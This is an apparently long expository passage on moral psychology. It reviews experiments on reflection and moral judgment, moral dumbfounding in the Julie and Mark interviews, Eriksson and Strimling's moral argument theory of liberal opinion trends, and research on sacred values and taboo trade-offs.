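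The experiments give Greene's theory little support. Across 68 studies with 14,003 participants, methods meant to increase or reduce deliberate thinking changed judgments by an average of only 0.06 standard deviations in the direction he predicts, which just missed statistical significance (95 percent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12, p = .057). Small studies with contrary results also seem to be missing from the literature, and one standard correction for this moves the estimate to −0.02. Some studies relied on delays or simple instructions, which may have produced little reflection, but the average effect was still only 0.11 in the studies that confirmed that their method had worked.

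These results make a large immediate effect of reflection on loyalty, authority and sanctity values less likely, because the theory that predicts such an effect has done poorly in the area where psychologists have tested it most. The experiments did not test those values directly, however.

### Minutes of thought and years of reflection

These experiments mostly test whether people override an intuition at the moment they answer. Suppose a liberal feels that insulting a flag is wrong but reasons her way to a different answer each time she is asked. Under time pressure, she should be more likely to say it is wrong. The large time-pressure experiments found no such effect, which is the best evidence so far against the idea that people with weak binding values are continually suppressing strong ones.

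But reflection could also work slowly. A man who decided at nineteen, after a year of arguing with his parents, that he owed them no obedience may have made that conclusion his intuition by forty, and so answer a question about authority in two seconds. Time pressure would not undo his year of argument, and ten minutes of logic training would not reproduce it, because the training gives people no new arguments about obedience and no occasion to compare their views about parents with their views about employers or priests. The lack of an immediate effect therefore doesn't show whether years of reflection weaken binding values.

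Even if analytic training made people care more about fairness, they might return to their old views within hours. To learn about the effects of prolonged reflection, researchers would need to randomly assign people to spend several weeks examining a question such as what children owe their parents, with good arguments on both sides, and then measure their values again months later. Another group would have to spend the same time on a question about cruelty or fairness, so that researchers could tell whether prolonged questioning weakens binding values in particular or moral convictions in general.

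## What happens when people must justify a judgment about a harmless act

In most of these experiments, people answered a questionnaire alone. In ordinary life, other people ask them why. A woman says at dinner that her neighbor did wrong by cutting up an old flag for cleaning rags, and her nephew asks who it hurt. She mentions veterans, and he points out that none of them saw it. She says a flag deserves respect, and he says it is a piece of cloth. He accepts only reasons that name a victim, so his questions challenge her views about loyalty but would not challenge her views about theft.

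A person who must justify her judgment might give it up, or she might keep it and stop voicing it. Only giving it up would weaken the value itself, though the two responses could look the same in a survey.

### Harmless offenses in Brazil and the United States

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, used the flag story and similar stories to find out who condemns offensive but harmless acts. They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia, in Porto Alegre in the prosperous south of Brazil, and in Recife in the poorer northeast. The sample in each city included 30 adults and 30 children of higher social class, and the same numbers of lower social class. The higher-class adults were university students.

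The adults heard five stories. One was about the woman with the flag. The others were about a son who breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave, a family that eats its dog after a car kills it, a brother and sister who kiss passionately in secret, and a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. After each story, the interviewer asked the adults whether the act hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother them, and whether someone should stop or punish the actor. The interviewer also described one country where people often do this and another where they never do, and asked whether both customs were acceptable. Anyone who called one of the customs bad was treating the act as wrong everywhere.

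| Adults | Would be bothered | Stop or punish | Wrong everywhere | Wrong everywhere, if harmless but bothersome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, lower class | 61% | 63% | 70% | 76% |
| Recife, higher class | 50% | 35% | 26% | 33% |
| Porto Alegre, lower class | 63% | 57% | 64% | 79% |
| Porto Alegre, higher class | 44% | 34% | 29% | 28% |
| Philadelphia, lower class | 73% | 63% | 63% | 60% |
| Philadelphia, higher class | 65% | 19% | 14% | 10% |

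The first three columns give the average share of the five stories. The last column covers only cases where the person said the act hurt nobody but would bother them to see.

Social class affected people's judgments more than country did. The Philadelphia students would have been bothered by 65 percent of the acts, slightly more than lower-class adults in either Brazilian city, but they did not treat those feelings as grounds for condemnation. Haidt and colleagues suggest that such groups have a rule of conversation that nobody may condemn an act without pointing to a victim. When the students explained their judgments, 59 percent of their answers concerned harm, rights, justice or freedom of choice, compared with 16 percent among lower-class adults in the same city. Lower-class adults more often just restated the norm, for example by saying that it is wrong to eat your dog.

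The study cannot show that demands for reasons caused this difference, since the classes also differed in schooling and, in Philadelphia, in race and religion. The children's answers suggest that people can learn the rule without much reflection. Philadelphia private-school pupils aged ten to twelve called the flag, promise and dog acts wrong everywhere about 31 percent of the time, against 71 percent for public-school pupils. Few ten-year-olds have worked out a theory of harmless wrongdoing, so they more likely learned from parents and teachers which reasons count.

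### The interviews about Julie and Mark

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) pressed people much harder for reasons. They told about 30 students at the University of Virginia a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while traveling in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer then argued against any reason the students gave for condemning them, bringing up the contraception if a student mentioned inbreeding, or the lack of emotional damage if a student mentioned that. Many students ended up saying that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but knew that it was. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding, which means holding on to a moral judgment without supporting reasons.

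*The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that 20 percent of the students said at first that the act was OK, and 32 percent said so by the end. The interviews changed the minds of only about four people. This fits poorly with the idea that having to justify sanctity values weakens them, because most of the students kept their judgment even after losing the argument.

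Royzman and colleagues suspected that the story had not really answered the students' objections, because the students did not believe it. They asked 24 other students to rate how believable parts of it were, on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, these students rated the claim that Julie and Mark would keep their secret at 83, the claim that their relationship would not suffer at 25, and the claim that nobody would face bad consequences at 20. There was already a sign of this problem in the 1993 study, where the story about the kissing siblings was the only one in which most adults named someone who might get hurt.

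Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 students in their second study, and 21 condemned the act. The students chose their reasons from a list, heard the interviewer insist that no harm had occurred or would occur, and then chose again. The average number of reasons fell from about two to 0.3, and 15 students said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. None of the 19 who heard the counterargument changed their verdict.

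These students showed the usual signs of being dumbfounded. But at the end, all 21 said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all 17 agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressured or had thought the rules required them to assume there was no harm. Their beliefs had hardly changed during the interview, even though the students had stopped defending them.

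### How common dumbfounding is

In a third study of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues counted people as lacking reasons for condemning Julie and Mark's act only if they believed that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen students held both beliefs, and four of them had condemned the act. In follow-up interviews, one of the four said that he had only been describing the prevailing norm, one withdrew her judgment, and one gave up the principle about harm. The fourth kept both the judgment and the principle but could not reconcile them, so by this standard one of the 53 students condemned the act without reasons.

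The study cannot establish that dumbfounding is as rare as that figure suggests. Only 14 people could have qualified as dumbfounded, and one did, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from nearly 0 to about 34 percent. The test also counts the belief that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself as a supporting reason. A student who says that incest is just wrong therefore has a reason by definition, even if she can say little more.

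McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, tried to elicit the effect more systematically because the original study had never been directly replicated or published in a peer-reviewed journal. They looked for two signs: people admitting that they had no reasons, and people offering only an unsupported declaration such as "it's just wrong." In two of their studies, 20 and 16 percent of participants were dumbfounded, or 32 and 24 percent when unsupported declarations in written answers were also counted. Rates also depended on whether participants faced an interviewer or a computer. Dumbfounding therefore seems real but less common than the original interviews suggested, and its frequency depends partly on whether researchers accept "it's just wrong" as a reason.

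The original interviewers told students that an act is not wrong just because it is disgusting. But agreeing that people should not do disgusting things, even if no one is harmed, counts as a sign of sanctity values on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Royzman and colleagues point out that the interviewers had ruled out the reason that someone who values sanctity would want to give. The interviewers also offered participants juice in which they had dipped a sterilized cockroach, and treated continued refusal as dumbfounding. Royzman and colleagues reply that expecting the drink to be unpleasant is a good reason to refuse it.

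### Whether perceived harm explains sanctity judgments

The students' disbelief fits a theory by the psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein, who argue that people judge every kind of wrong by comparing it with a template in which someone intentionally harms a vulnerable victim. On this view, an act seems degrading or impure to the extent that people see a victim. That victim might be the actor's future self, a family or a whole society. According to Royzman and colleagues, research by Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward suggests that people quickly and automatically infer harm even from acts such as sexually defiling a corpse.

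Defenders of moral foundations theory can point to the last column of the table. When lower-class adults said an act bothered them but hurt nobody, they still called it wrong everywhere in 60 to 79 percent of cases. The interviewers had counted any victim people mentioned, including the mother's spirit and the flag, so an overly narrow definition of harm does not explain this result. Gray and Schein could reply that people may sense harm without reporting it. But if they can appeal to harm that people explicitly deny, their theory becomes hard to test.

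Haidt and colleagues also argue that people can condemn an act first, which then leads them to look for harm. One child who condemned the woman with the flag hesitantly suggested that the rags might clog the drain. Gray and Schein agree that seeing a wrong can lead people to see a victim, but the two sides disagree about whether condemnation can persist when people see no victim.

The way people judge accidents is another argument for a separate sanctity foundation. In experiments by Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe, people judged someone who accidentally poisoned a coworker's coffee much less harshly than someone who did it on purpose. Whether the act was accidental mattered much less when someone washed out their mouth with urine. If sanctity judgments were just harm judgments, a lack of intent should excuse both acts about equally.

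Gray and Jonathan Keeney objected that researchers had compared acts that differ in other ways, because the typical sanctity violation is weirder and less serious than the typical harmful act. Sweetman and McManus, in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, tested this objection with 234 Americans and better-matched everyday acts. In one pair, somebody about to leave a full elevator either farts or presses all the buttons. Intent still mattered less for the sanctity violations, but the difference was small, so poor matching explains much of the original difference but not all of it. Sweetman and McManus conclude that the result fits separate moral systems, but would also fit a single system that weighs intent differently for different kinds of act.

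### What each account predicts after reflection

Suppose a man condemns the family that ate its dog and says the meat could have made them ill. A vet then convinces him that the meat was safe. If he based his judgment on perceived harm, he should drop it unless he sees some other harm. If sanctity is a basic value, he should still condemn the family but have less to say when someone asks why.

If Gray and Schein are right, reflection can weaken sanctity values by correcting mistakes about who gets hurt, which is a good reason to change one's mind. Reflection would also strengthen these values wherever people discovered a real victim they had overlooked. If sanctity is instead a basic value, learning that an act is harmless doesn't remove the original reason for judging it wrong. A person might still abandon the judgment, but only after also accepting that nothing is wrong without a victim,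 which is a moral principle rather than a fact about the act.

The dumbfounding interviews do not clearly test these predictions. People kept condemning Julie and Mark after interviewers told them that no harm occurred, but most of the students in Royzman and colleagues' study never accepted that claim, so the interviewers had not corrected any belief.

The third study comes closer. Students who doubted that the relationship would survive unharmed were much more likely to condemn the act, and disgust no longer predicted condemnation once the researchers controlled for this doubt. But the students judged the act four weeks before they answered the questions about harm, so some may have expected harm because they already condemned the act. For a proper test, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to receive convincing evidence that an act is harmless, check that they believe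 it, and see whether their judgment changes.

### Having no reason and failing to state one

A value can have a reason behind it even if the person who holds it cannot say what the reason is. Similarly, English speakers say "a big red car," not "a red big car," though most could not state the rule they are following. Stating a reason also doesn't guarantee that anything counts in the value's favor, as the child's worry about the drain illustrates.

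Many of the students in Royzman and colleagues' study had reasons and could state them, but withdrew them to be cooperative. An interviewer hears much the same answer from someone who has no reason, someone who cannot put a reason into words, and someone who thinks her reason is against the rules.

The online course notes *Moral Dumbfounding* quote a report by Haidt and Björklund (2008) that people were more often dumbfounded under cognitive load, though their judgments and openness to persuasion did not change. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2023) also found that load can make people give fewer reasons. Perhaps distraction kept people from retrieving reasons they already had, or perhaps people normally make up their reasons on the spot and were too distracted to do so. In either case, how well people defend a judgment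 depends partly on how distracted they are, which has no bearing on whether the judgment is sound.

Dumbfounding is therefore evidence about the person answering, but only weak evidence about whether the value is justified. To conclude that a sanctity norm has no reason behind it, someone would have to examine the best possible reasons for it, including any its holders have never thought of. For example, the custom might serve a useful function that nobody has noticed.

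Care has an advantage in these interviews because people aren't asked to justify it. In Royzman and colleagues' third study, some students said that breaking a moral norm is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. When the researchers asked for a further reason, about 71 percent of those students' answers appealed to bad consequences for people in general. Neither the students nor the researchers asked why bad consequences matter. If asked, someone might well say that hurting people is just wrong, an answer of the kind that counts as a sign of dumbfounding when the subject is incest.

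## Why arguments from harm and fairness win over more people

Someone who argues that a law hurts people rarely has to explain why hurting people is bad, because nearly everyone already thinks so. If the same person argues that the law profanes marriage, some listeners accept the point and others don't see why it matters. Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling, who study cultural change in Sweden, think this difference explains why public opinion on moral issues has become more liberal. Their moral argument theory requires only that people keep arguing with one another, not that anyone override an intuition or fail to defend a value.

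Eriksson and Strimling (2015), in *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion*, began with a puzzle in the General Social Survey, which has polled Americans since 1972. Americans became much more liberal on many moral issues, but the share who called themselves liberal fell slightly.

| Answer | Early 1970s | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexual relations are morally acceptable | 11% | 42% |
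| Sex before marriage is morally acceptable | 27% | 56% |
| A gay man may teach in a college | 48% | 83% |
| A communist's book may stay in the library | 53% | 71% |
| Approves of sex education | 79% | 89% |
| Calls himself or herself liberal | 31% | 28% |

Their explanation starts from the finding that liberals mostly care about harm and fairness, while conservatives also care about loyalty, authority and sanctity. Suppose Anna cares only about harm and fairness, Bill cares about sanctity too, and both are unsure about same-sex marriage. The argument that a ban treats gay couples unfairly could persuade either of them, but the argument that marriage between two men is impure could persuade only Bill. Over the years, Anna may come to approve of same-sex marriage and is then unlikely to change back, while Bill may go back and forth. But once Anna approves, she argues for approval, so Bill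 hears more arguments on that side.

### How the model works

Eriksson and Strimling turned this story into a pair of equations, one for liberals (L) and one for conservatives (C). Each group has four quantities:

- **q** is the share of the group who hold the position that harm and fairness arguments favor.
- **G** is how likely members are to hear and consider an argument from the other group, compared with one from their own group. At 1 they listen to both equally, and at 0.2 they listen to the other group a fifth as much.
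- **P** is how easily an argument moves members away from the position their values favor, compared with how easily one moves them towards it. At 1 they move equally easily in both directions.
- **I** is how much members let arguments influence them at all.

Support among liberals changes at this rate:

dqL/dt = IL × [(1 − qL)(qL + GL·qC) − PL·qL((1 − qL) + GL(1 − qC))]

The first product covers liberals who oppose the position and hear someone argue for it. The second covers liberals who support it and hear someone argue against it, and PL shrinks this product because many of those arguments appeal to values that liberals don't share. The equation for conservatives has the same form, but with PC shrinking their movement towards the position. If conservatives respond equally to both kinds of argument, PC is 1 and most of the terms cancel:

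dqC/dt = IC·GC(qL − qC)

Suppose 60 percent of liberals and 30 percent of conservatives support same-sex marriage. Let G be 0.2 and I be 1 for both groups, and let PL be 0.5. For liberals, the first product is 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.06) = 0.264, and the second is 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.4 + 0.14) = 0.162. Support among liberals therefore rises at a rate of 0.264 − 0.162 = 0.102, or about 10 percentage points per unit of time. Among conservatives, it rises at a rate of 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

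Now let PL be 1, so that liberals also respond equally to both kinds of argument. Their second product doubles to 0.324, and their support falls at a rate of 0.06, as fast as conservative support rises. Discussion alone makes the groups more alike, but if they are the same size, total support stays at 45 percent. Opinion drifts in one direction only if at least one group finds one side's arguments easier to accept.

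The model also predicts where opinion settles. Eriksson and Strimling simulated the first four cases below, and the percentages follow from their equations. Liberals listen to both groups equally in every case.

| PL | PC | GC | Liberals in favor | Conservatives in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 47% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 95% | 71% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 86% | 35% |
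| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

If liberals become harder to talk out of their position (PL falls from 0.5 to 0.25), support among conservatives rises from 33 to 71 percent, even though conservatives respond to arguments as before. If conservatives listen to liberals half as much, support falls in both groups. Eriksson and Strimling therefore expect opinion to drift only where people can speak freely and the media are diverse, since a conservative media monopoly could cancel the effect.

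Influence (I) affects how fast opinion moves but not where it ends up. Luttrell and Togans (2021) summarize evidence that the more people see an attitude in moral terms, the less they change it in response to persuasive arguments or group pressure. In the model, this resistance only slows the drift, provided people resist arguments from both sides equally.

### How researchers measure argument advantage

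To test the theory, researchers need to know which side of an issue harm and fairness arguments favor, without assuming it is the liberal side. In *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (2021), Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues asked 568 Americans moral questions from the General Social Survey. After answering a question, participants were given a list of general arguments, such as "someone is cruel" or "someone shows a lack of loyalty," and ticked those that applied to their answer. They then ticked those they expected someone with the opposite answer to choose.

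Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions*, explain how to turn the ticks into a score. They count four kinds of argument as acceptable to nearly everyone: harm, violence, fairness and liberty. For each participant, the argument advantage of answering "yes" is the share of these four kinds that support "yes" minus the share that support "no." Suppose someone thinks that harm and fairness arguments support a ban on prayer in public schools, and that a liberty argument counts against it. The ban's advantage is then:

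2/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25

The researchers average this figure over everyone who judged the question. Scores can range from −1 to 1, but those for 27 opinions from the American National Election Studies, another long-running survey, ranged only from −0.24 to 0.28. Most issues have some widely acceptable arguments on each side.

Scores from liberals and conservatives correlated at .92, which suggests that people weren't simply ticking more arguments for their own side. Conservatives who oppose same-sex marriage, for example, apparently recognize that fairness is an argument for it. Vartanova and colleagues also found strong agreement between men and women, between younger and older people, and between the United States, Britain, Israel and Brazil.

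The score does not measure how good an argument is. A strong argument about liberty counts the same as a weak one if equally many people tick it. The fairness arguments on the list concern unequal treatment, denied rights and acting unfairly, and none explicitly concerns reward in proportion to merit. A high score may therefore reflect equality more than proportionality.

Results can also depend on which arguments researchers count. The group's early work counted only harm and fairness arguments, and according to the magazine Nautilus, the researchers found these much less clear-cut for abortion than for gay rights. Their later work added violence and liberty, and legal abortion then had an advantage. Nearly everyone may accept liberty arguments too, but counting them means that care and fairness are no longer the only values behind the drift.

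### Opinion trends in the United States and elsewhere

In 2019 the group tested the theory on 44 years of American polling. As predicted, positions with an argument advantage were more popular among liberals, gained support among both liberals and conservatives, and gained it faster when the advantage was larger. According to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, the study covered 74 issues. In the same piece, Strimling explains that support for gay rights grew quickly because the case for same-sex marriage rests on fairness and the case against it on authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia and banning pornography moved more slowly because both sides have powerful arguments.

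Later studies found the same pattern. Across 27 opinions from the American National Election Studies, argument advantage correlated at .61 with the change in support over time. When Eriksson and colleagues combined these with 81 opinions from the General Social Survey, the position with the advantage was more common among liberals on 90 of the 108 issues. The position with the better harm and fairness arguments is therefore usually the liberal one, though not by definition.

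In *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025), Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies. They took argument advantages from 965 Americans and Greeks, two groups with nearly identical scores, and compared them with opinion trends in international surveys. The correlation was .63 (95 percent confidence interval .36 to .83), and the link was stronger in societies where people gave care and fairness more weight relative to binding values. Acceptance of homosexuality had one of the largest advantages and rose fastest; the odds that a person accepted it nearly doubled each decade.

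The theory failed on some issues. Giving immigrants the same rights as citizens had one of the largest advantages in harm and fairness arguments, but support for it fell. Strimling and colleagues treat that as an outlier, but in their results the theory also clearly failed on parents beating their children, which became more accepted across 35 countries although harm and fairness arguments count against it. Homosexuality, premarital sex, extramarital sex and abortion each appear more than once among the 33 issues, so fewer than 33 are distinct.

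A harder problem is that researchers measured the arguments after most of the change had happened. People today may tick fairness as an argument for same-sex marriage because campaigners spent decades presenting it that way. In 1972 an American might have ticked different arguments. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same over time. The group has also used the scores to predict changes between one survey and the next, which hindsight cannot explain. But opinion trends tend to persist, so anything that correlates with past trends will also predict the next few years fairly well.

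### People who discuss politics more and people with larger vocabularies

If discussion drives the drift, liberals who talk about politics more should have moved further, while conservatives who talk more should have moved little, because they hear persuasive arguments in both directions. Eriksson and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 4,395 people from the General Social Survey and 17,653 from the American National Election Studies. In both surveys, liberals who discussed politics one standard deviation more often had 1.13 times the odds of holding the advantaged opinion. If 60 percent of liberals hold an opinion, that would mean about 63 percent of those who talk that much more hold it. The difference was larger on issues with a larger argument advantage, as the theory predicts.

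Among conservatives, discussion made no detectable difference in the General Social Survey. In the American National Election Studies, conservatives who talked more were slightly less likely to hold the advantaged opinion, a statistically significant difference. This fits the model if conservatives who talk a lot mostly talk to each other. A simpler explanation that also fits is that people learn what their own side thinks by talking about politics. But that doesn't explain why argument advantage matters so much among liberals, unless the liberal position is also best known on the issues with the largest advantages. Both surveys also measured discussion at only one point in time, so they cannot show that talking came before the opinion.

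The group then applied the theory to cognitive ability. An argument can change people's minds only if they understand it, so those with better verbal skills should hold opinions that match their values more closely. Liberals who care about harm and fairness will then hold more consistently liberal opinions, but conservatives who care about all five foundations will find that their values often support both sides of an issue, however well they understand the arguments.

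*Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 35 policies in the General Social Survey, using a ten-word vocabulary test. The larger a policy's argument advantage, the more its support rose with vocabulary scores (r = .85 across the policies). This relationship was much steeper among liberals, even after the researchers controlled for education, income and media use. On legal abortion, conservatives with high and low scores hardly differed, but low-scoring extreme liberals were closer to conservatives than to other extreme liberals.

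These results fit better with the idea that ability helps people apply the values they already have than with the idea that clever people simply see through binding values. If clever people did see through them, verbally able conservatives should also be noticeably more liberal on abortion. *The Value Clarification Hypothesis*, a preprint, reports the same asymmetry for education. But the evidence is indirect, because a vocabulary test doesn't measure whether people understand arguments, and whether people call themselves liberal or conservative only roughly indicates which values they hold.

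### What happens when people read the arguments

Experiments can test the central assumption directly because researchers choose which arguments people read. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports a study of 375 people. *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, from the Institute for Futures Studies, describes the procedure. The participants, all Americans, first reported their values and political views, then took positions on nine issues, including military spending, health care and same-sex marriage. They then read brief arguments, some appealing to care and fairness and others to loyalty, authority and respect for tradition.

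Care and fairness arguments changed opinions among both liberals and conservatives, while arguments from loyalty, authority and sanctity worked only on conservatives. People's own values were a better predictor of which arguments persuaded them than their political affiliation was. The theory predicts this result, which is stronger evidence than the survey correlations.

But 375 people is a small sample for comparing how different groups respond to different arguments. The theory also requires more than an immediate change of opinion, because the effect spreads only if people keep their new view long enough to argue for it themselves.

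Strimling and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier experiments had mixed results. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* describes one such experiment, with 397 people during the 2016 presidential election. Conservatives who read a loyalty-based message against Donald Trump supported him less than conservatives who read a fairness-based one. Conservatives may therefore find loyalty arguments more persuasive than fairness arguments, which would put the model's PC below 1 on issues where the two conflict.

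A modest preference of this kind would not stop the drift. If PL is 0.25 and both groups listen to everyone equally, the equations predict permanent disagreement only when the preference is strong enough to put PC below about 0.57. If conservatives moved towards the harm-and-fairness position 60 percent as easily as away from it, they would all eventually accept it. Researchers have not measured PC precisely enough to show which outcome to expect.

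### Other explanations for liberal trends

Binding values may themselves have weakened. If Americans came to care less about sanctity, positions that rest on it would lose support even if nobody argued about them. This explanation is hard to separate from moral argument theory using the global data. Strimling and colleagues found that an advantage in loyalty, authority and sanctity arguments correlated at −.65 with opinion change, while an advantage in harm, fairness and liberty arguments correlated at .63. They take this as support for their theory, but a decline in binding values, including one caused by generational replacement, would produce the same pattern. Generational replacement cannot explain all of the change, however, because support for same-sex marriage rose too fast, as Eriksson and Strimling point out.

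Events and campaigns also change opinion. Eriksson and colleagues mention social movements, shifts in media coverage and critical moments in a country's politics, but argue that these mostly cause temporary changes. Their theory is meant to explain why so many issues move in the same direction over decades. But campaigns can also last for decades, and people may find it easier to build a movement around rights than around purity. The researchers could not control for how much coverage each issue received. If issues with an argument advantage also attract the best-organized campaigns, some of the change that the researchers attribute to arguments will be due to the campaigns.

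Eriksson and colleagues argue that even if politicians, journalists and professors became liberal first and everyone else followed, this leaves open why those people changed their minds. In the model, if both groups respond equally to both sides' arguments and conservatives merely hear more from liberals, conservatives will move towards the liberals' starting point, but liberals will not move beyond it. In the American data, liberals kept moving as well. An explanation based on unequal influence therefore needs another reason for liberals to move, and argument advantage is one possibility.

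Practical changes can come before any argument. Strimling and colleagues note that unmarried couples began living together in Stockholm in the 1800s, which researchers have attributed to the rising cost of getting married. People may also change their minds about homosexuality when a cousin comes out, without hearing any argument. Such explanations probably account for part of the trend on particular issues, but they are less able to explain why one score, based on which arguments people tick, predicts trends on issues as different as divorce and protest marches.

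### Why popularity is not evidence of truth

Neither equation has a term for whether a position is correct. P depends on how readily people accept an argument, and people can readily accept a bad one. If a newspaper falsely reports that a vaccine injures children, opponents of the vaccine have an argument from harm that could persuade both liberals and conservatives. The model would predict growing opposition as long as people find the argument relevant. Conversely, if adults do owe their parents some obedience, a sound argument for that duty would still persuade mainly people who already care about authority.

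A defender of liberal trends could answer that nearly everyone accepts arguments from harm because harm obviously matters. That may well be right, but people's agreement is evidence that harm matters only if they agree for reasons connected with whether it does. They might agree because everyone has been hurt and disliked it, which would make the premise popular whether or not loyalty matters just as much. The same problem would arise for an idealization procedure that relied on discussion.

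### Changing an opinion without changing a value

If the theory is right, a country could become far more liberal on every issue in the survey without any weakening of binding values, so the table of American trends is not by itself evidence that those values weakened. Values never change in the model. PL and PC stay the same throughout, and conservatives can go from 30 percent support to 100 percent while finding arguments about sanctity exactly as persuasive as they did at the start. They change their minds because they hear more arguments from the other side.

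People's scores on value questionnaires can also differ from their opinions. In the British studies that Dolan describes, people with higher cognitive ability endorsed care, fairness and the binding values less strongly. But in the American data, people with larger vocabularies were more likely to hold the opinions that harm, fairness and liberty arguments support. Both results could hold for the same person, since someone who rates every value a little lower may still apply care and fairness more consistently when judging a law.

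Researchers could separate the two kinds of change by surveying the same people over several years about both their values and their opinions on particular issues. If opinions changed first and sanctity scores fell later, arguing about issues might gradually weaken the value behind them, perhaps because people stop using it. If opinions changed but sanctity scores didn't, people might be applying the value to new cases. For example, Bill could come to support same-sex marriage because a ban seems unfair, but still believe that marriage is sacred and be annoyed when his nephew and the groom decide not to marry in church.

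## Sacred values under explicit cost-benefit reasoning

Bill can come to support same-sex marriage because he lets unfairness outweigh impurity. People also hold values that they let nothing outweigh. Suppose a developer offers a widow $50,000 to move her husband's grave. She refuses, and doubling the offer only insults her more.

The developer is reasoning about costs and benefits, so he needs an exchange rate between the grave and money. In the simplest version, a person gives each good a weight and accepts a deal if:

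money gained > (weight of the grave ÷ weight of money) × damage to the grave

The ratio in brackets is the exchange rate. If the widow would move the grave for $2 million, the ratio is finite. If she would refuse any sum, the ratio is infinite and the calculation cannot help her decide.

Psychologists call this a sacred value or a protected value. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines it as a value that a moral community treats as infinitely or transcendently important, so that its members may not compare it with ordinary goods. Part of holding such a value is therefore refusing to say what one would trade for it. Even if the widow asked for $2 billion, she would be conceding that the grave has a price.

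A taboo trade-off is a choice between a sacred value and an ordinary good such as money, while a tragic trade-off is a choice between two sacred values, such as the lives of two children.

### The hospital administrator

Tetlock and colleagues asked 228 people to judge a decision by Robert, who manages care at a hospital. In the taboo version, Robert could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for Johnny, a dying five-year-old, or on other needs such as better equipment and higher salaries for doctors. In the tragic version, he had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would get it. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others read that he found it very difficult and took a long time. The researchers combined several of the participants' ratings of his decision into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

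| Robert's choice | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| A child's life or money (taboo) | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One child's life or another's (tragic) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People wanted Robert to think for a long time when he was choosing which of two children to save, but not when he was choosing between saving one child, Johnny, and spending the money on the hospital's other needs. In the second case, they were least outraged when he immediately chose to save Johnny (1.51) and most outraged when he chose the hospital's other needs after long thought (5.71). When he saved Johnny after long thought, the outrage score was still about 3.4.

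This looks like a taboo on comparing, but there is another explanation. In the slow version, Robert also found the decision difficult, so he was presumably tempted to choose the equipment and let Johnny die. It is sensible to distrust him because he might do that next time, even if comparing is harmless in itself.

### Moral cleansing and reframing

Tetlock and colleagues also expected that merely thinking about a taboo trade-off would make people feel tainted and lead them to reaffirm the value, a response they call moral cleansing. People who read the taboo version were more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign than those who read the tragic one (4.88 versus 4.06 on a 7-point scale).

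In an earlier experiment, 127 students from campus political groups judged deals such as buying votes, body parts or the right to adopt an orphan, and said how willing they were to campaign against legalizing the sale of adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives were about a point more willing to campaign if they had judged the deals first. Libertarians were hardly outraged by the deals and had little interest in campaigning, regardless of the order.

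The researchers acknowledge that participants may not have felt tainted. Reading about the deals or the organ shortage may instead have convinced them that the campaigns were needed. Either way, thinking about a taboo trade-off made most people more committed to the value, at least for a few minutes and in what they said they would do.

Outrage can fade when someone describes the trade differently. Bet On It's *Tetlock and Taboo* reports that 90 percent of people in one of Tetlock's surveys opposed markets in organs and adoption. But people softened their opposition to organ sales once convinced that sales would save lives, that the poor would get help to buy organs, and that nobody would have to sell one out of desperation. Their choice had changed from one between the human body and money to one between the human body and human lives. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) concludes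 that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic.

Reframing probably works best when, as with organ sales, it can draw on arguments from harm and fairness.

Taboos can also grow stronger. Tetlock and colleagues note that between the Civil War and the First World War, Americans stopped accepting that a man could pay someone else to do his military service. Paying to avoid this duty to the country became less acceptable while the market economy was expanding.

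### Counterexamples and small risks

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, propose that these values come from rules about actions, so people care about whether they take part in a transaction as well as what results from it. For example, people with a protected value for forests say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase would not affect any forest.

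Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, suspected that many of these rules are overgeneralizations. Someone might say that nothing could justify cutting down a rainforest because they haven't thought of a benefit such as a cure for malaria. They asked 50 students about 13 acts, such as felling an old forest or electing a politician who had made racist comments. On average, the students called 57 percent of the acts unacceptable however great the benefits. When the interviewer asked them to imagine a benefit that would justify these acts, they thought of one about half the time but changed only about 10 percent of their answers.

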